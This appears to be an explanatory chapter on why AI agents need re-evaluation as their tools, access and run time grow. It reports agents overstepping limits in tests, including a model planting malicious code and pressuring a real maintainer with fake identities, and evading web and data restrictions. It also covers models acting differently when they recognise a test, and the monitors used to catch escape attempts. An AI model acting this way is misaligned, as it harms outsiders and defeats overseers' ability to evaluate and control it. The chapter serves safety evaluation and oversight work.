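Giving an agent more tools, access or time takes a few minutes on a settings page. The model stays the same, so a log of model versions would not record the change.

Extensions can interact, as wind and obstacles did for the reconnaissance drone. An agent that can read students' home addresses but has no internet access cannot publish them, and neither can an agent that has internet access but no student records. Both could pass their own tests, but an agent with both permissions could publish the addresses.

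A longer task is more likely to include a harmful action, even if each step is as safe as before. If one action in 10,000 does harm, the chance of at least one harmful action is 0.2 per cent in a task of 20 actions and 18 per cent in a task of 2,000. More time also makes an agent more capable. The UK government's AI Security Institute let Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview use up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) to attack simulated networks. The model's results were still improving at that limit, so a test that stopped at 10 million tokens would have understated what it could do.

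### How autonomy grows in use

Users also broaden an agent's operating conditions, often just by getting used to it. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, examined how people use Claude Code, its programming agent. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile for uninterrupted work rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The median stayed at about 45 seconds, so the growth was almost entirely in rare long runs. The increase was smooth across model releases, which suggests that new models were not the main cause.

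Experienced users also approve fewer actions individually. New users let the agent act without such approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. The two groups may differ in more than experience, since people who distrust the agent are unlikely to use it for 750 sessions. Among Anthropic's staff, average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This is some evidence that staff intervened less because the agent needed less help, but they work for the company that makes it.

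Anthropic thinks AI agents could work with more autonomy than they do now. It cites an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time at tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, and compares this with a longest typical run of about 42 minutes. The comparison is loose, because METR's figure is the time a person would need, while the run length is the time the agent spends working. A 50 per cent success rate also doesn't justify leaving the results unchecked.

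Product design pushes in the same direction. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes a range from one agent on one task to software that takes work from a queue or a schedule and hands it to many agents. With such software, people practise "management by exception", stepping in only when something fails. In the mail room, the exception would be a student's complaint, which would come only after the failure had affected the student.

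### When developers evaluate again

The companies that build the models have their own rules on when to repeat an evaluation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, requires a risk report "every 3-6 months". Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, also requires a separate analysis of an individual model in two situations:

- Anthropic publicly deploys a model that it considers "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public.
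- Anthropic determines that a model in internal use could pose risks, from misalignment or automated research, that "significantly exceed" those of all such models. It then has 30 days to publish.

The timing rules set no checkpoints during training. For internal use, the 30 days start when the company reaches its judgement, and its staff may already be using the model by then.

New tools and wider access are not among the triggers. The closest rule is that a risk report must cover any internal model that Anthropic is using for "large-scale, fully autonomous research", so a change of use can bring a model into scope. Anthropic must also disclose noteworthy changes to the safeguards it described in a report, generally in the next one. Each report may describe the situation as it stood 30 days before publication, and the next may follow six months later. If Anthropic relaxed a safeguard the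 day after that cut-off, the public might not learn of it for about seven months.

OpenAI and Google rely on capability thresholds. Under its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model that reaches the "Critical" threshold also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it. The framework also covers significant changes in an existing model's deployment, such as major new features, if they mean the earlier assessment no longer applies. These changes could include new tools, though OpenAI decides what is significant.

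Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April 2026, is also based on capability levels that call for extra safeguards. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, considers it an improvement but criticises it for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* similarly criticises Anthropic's reports for still depending largely on what the company says about itself.

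All three companies address how often to evaluate, as do six of the other nine developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. But a capability threshold is a weak trigger when an agent's operating envelope widens, because the effect of a new tool goes undetected unless somebody measures the capability again with the tool attached. The threshold may also miss ordinary harm entirely. For example, the power to issue refunds brings an agent no closer to building a weapon, but it lets the agent empty the mail room's account.

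OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from what it had learned, which is how staged permission should work. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had also paused its largest planned reinforcement-learning run and was preparing another version of its framework.

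### Two tests on the open internet

In July 2026, UK AISI tested seven models on simulated computer networks, where each agent had to solve a cybersecurity challenge. The testers gave the agents internet access, as a human attacker would have, and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

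In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer, who refused. AISI found no real-world harm but wrote that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance. AISI's general security monitoring flagged the behaviour on 28 July, three days after it began, and staff stopped every run within an hour.

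Several factors contributed to the agents going out of bounds. Some had faulty instructions that made the challenge look impossible by permitted means, although others with correct instructions also went out of bounds. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. AISI had also judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It now requires a justification for internet access in each case and is introducing monitoring that can block an action during a test.

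Anthropic's October review, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), describes four kinds of milder behaviour: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, working around restrictions on data, and evading the limits of a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

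An AI agent may have more access than its testers intended. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four earlier cases in which testers told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four because it left out a set of tests that nobody realised were online. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no further cases as serious. Testers can check whether the network actually enforces a restriction by trying to reach an outside address before the agent starts.

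### Closed tests and open ones

Without an internet connection, Mythos 5 could not have contacted the maintainer, and AISI would not have learned that it might try. A closed test protects outsiders by removing opportunities that the agent will have in open use, so the agent may behave well only because it had no chance to behave badly. Allowing those opportunities during a test puts people at risk who never agreed to take part.

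A simulated internet is the obvious compromise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 100 invented cybersecurity challenges, using another language model to produce the responses of every website and tool. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the task, and how often it wrote in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated.

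| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Called its tool results fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | under 10% |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5's score is weaker evidence for extending its permissions. Opus 5.5's stated reasons for holding back were mainly that an attack would be harmful or outside its task. GPT-5.5's were mainly practical obstacles, such as the difficulty of carrying out the attack. More tools or time could remove those obstacles. Järviniemi and colleagues call these stated reasons indicative, since many transcripts mixed several.

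### When a model recognises a test

A model's recognition that it is being tested can distort the result in either direction. It may attack websites more readily if it identifies them as simulated, so the result may overstate how readily it would attack real ones, but it may also behave better than usual if it detects a test of its conduct. The first effect makes GPT-6 Astra's 32 per cent hard to interpret, although its attacks still broke the rules of the task.

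The newer Claude models' low attack rates are hard to interpret because the models may have recognised that they were being tested. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test, meaning a test of its conduct, in only 2 per cent of runs, but it identified such a test 45 per cent of the time when the experimenters asked afterwards what the exercise was for. Anthropic's later models recognised the test much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot say how much of the fall in attacks comes from better alignment and how much from better recognition.

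A simple calculation shows how much evidence this can cost. Let a be the share of test runs that the model recognises, r its failure rate when it does not recognise a test, and s its failure rate when it does. The rate that testers observe is

(1 − a)r + as.

If a model recognises 90 per cent of tests and never fails when it recognises one, a true failure rate of 10 per cent in ordinary use would appear as 1 per cent in testing. Runs without a failure also provide weaker evidence. At 95 per cent confidence, 300 such runs would normally rule out failure rates above 1 per cent, but if the model recognised all but 30 of them as tests, they rule out only rates above 9.5 per cent.

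Testers cannot simply discard the runs in which a model mentions being tested, because it may recognise a test without mentioning it. In October 2025, Anthropic withheld full results from one set of tests of Claude Haiku 4.5, according to a passage that Willison quotes. The model had often written that it was being tested, and because all the tests were variants of three scenarios, the company expected that it had also recognised many of them without mentioning it.

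A model can also mistake reality for a test. In the July incident, Mythos 5 described real people as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the incident with simulated tools and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise. With all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it stopped in most samples but continued in 3 of 25. With so few samples, the true rate could be from about 3 to 31 per cent.

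When asked separately about the same situation, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person. Evaluators therefore learn little about how an agent will act on a long task by asking it. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model describes the setting as a simulation in its reasoning, because some models do this in real deployments too.

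### Safety cases that change after release

A safety case for a language model depends on assumptions about the model's behaviour and operating conditions, and these can fail within weeks of release. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system for revising the safety case as the model, its use and knowledge about its risks change. The system attaches safety performance indicators to the claims in the case, an idea borrowed from driverless cars. Software compares each claim with the latest information, flags those that no longer hold, and helps the developer find the parts of the safety case that depend on them. The paper demonstrates the method on a safety case template for cyberattacks.

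For example, a developer might claim that its model cannot break into a well-defended company network. Its evidence is that the model failed in simulated attacks limited to 10 million tokens each. The argument rests on an unstated assumption that users will not run the model for much longer. The developer can turn this assumption into an indicator by measuring the longest runs in service, with 10 million tokens as the threshold. When users begin to exceed it, the software marks the claim as unsupported. The developer can then cap the length of runs, repeat the tests with a higher token limit, or argue instead that its monitoring would catch an attack.

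That sequence doesn't require a new model or an accident, which is its advantage over a rule based on releases. But for the gravest risks, the first warning from an indicator may come too late, so Cârlan and colleagues stress that the initial argument still has to be right. Indicators also need data from systems in use, which developers can collect when a model runs on their computers, but not when people download it and run it on their own.

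Developers already publish related arguments. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed models that the company had already deployed and found a very low but "not fully negligible" risk of their autonomous actions contributing to a later catastrophe. METR reviewed the argument. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic corrected it to clarify that testers had tried to defeat one key component of the monitoring system, not the whole system. In a dynamic safety case, that correction would reopen every claim that relied on the whole system having passed, whereas people have to trace those claims by hand in a periodic report.

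### What carries over from physical systems

Staged permission suits software well. The mail room can have its agent propose refunds for a month while a clerk decides each one, then let it issue refunds of up to £10 itself. If something goes wrong, the mail room can withdraw that permission in seconds. The agent's proposals resemble the fighter aircraft's shadow decisions, but they are easier to collect, and a clerk can check them against the parcel records.

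Runtime monitors can also be used on AI agents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a monitor for the company's own evaluations that watches for attempts to escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks such actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. As with the robot's braking component, the owner has to test the monitor again when the operating envelope widens, because a monitor built for one agent's web requests may miss a plan divided among five agents.

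The reliability formulas apply less well to agents, because they assume independent trials. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs. If the runs were independent, the true rate would lie between about 10 and 36 per cent. But one agent left accounts and public messages on the internet, and later agents used them. One run could therefore lead to unsanctioned actions in later runs, so the real uncertainty is greater. Testers can prevent this by wiping everything between runs, but deployed agents share the same internet, and copies of a model have the same weaknesses.

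It is even less safe to assume that the mix of tasks will stay the same. When an agent succeeds, people give it harder work and check it less, so a good evaluation result changes the conditions the evaluation measured. Reweighting old results to match the new mix does not help with tasks that are new to the agent.

An agent also influences which situations it meets. The campus robot meets whatever puddles lie on its path, but an agent that fails by the permitted route may search for another, and can find a weakness that random testing would almost never reach. If one website in 10,000 has an exploitable flaw, a random sample of 100 sites has about a 1 per cent chance of including one, but an agent looking for such flaws may go straight to it. Evaluators therefore need to supplement random samples of ordinary work with tasks that give the agent an incentive to break its limits.

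The no-worse-than assumption tends to fail for new tools, because each tool adds ways to fail. If the mail room's agent has answered 3,000 emails without a serious mistake and is then allowed to issue refunds, its record is still some evidence about its replies, but none about how it handles refunds. Being able to issue refunds might even affect how it answers a student who asks for one.
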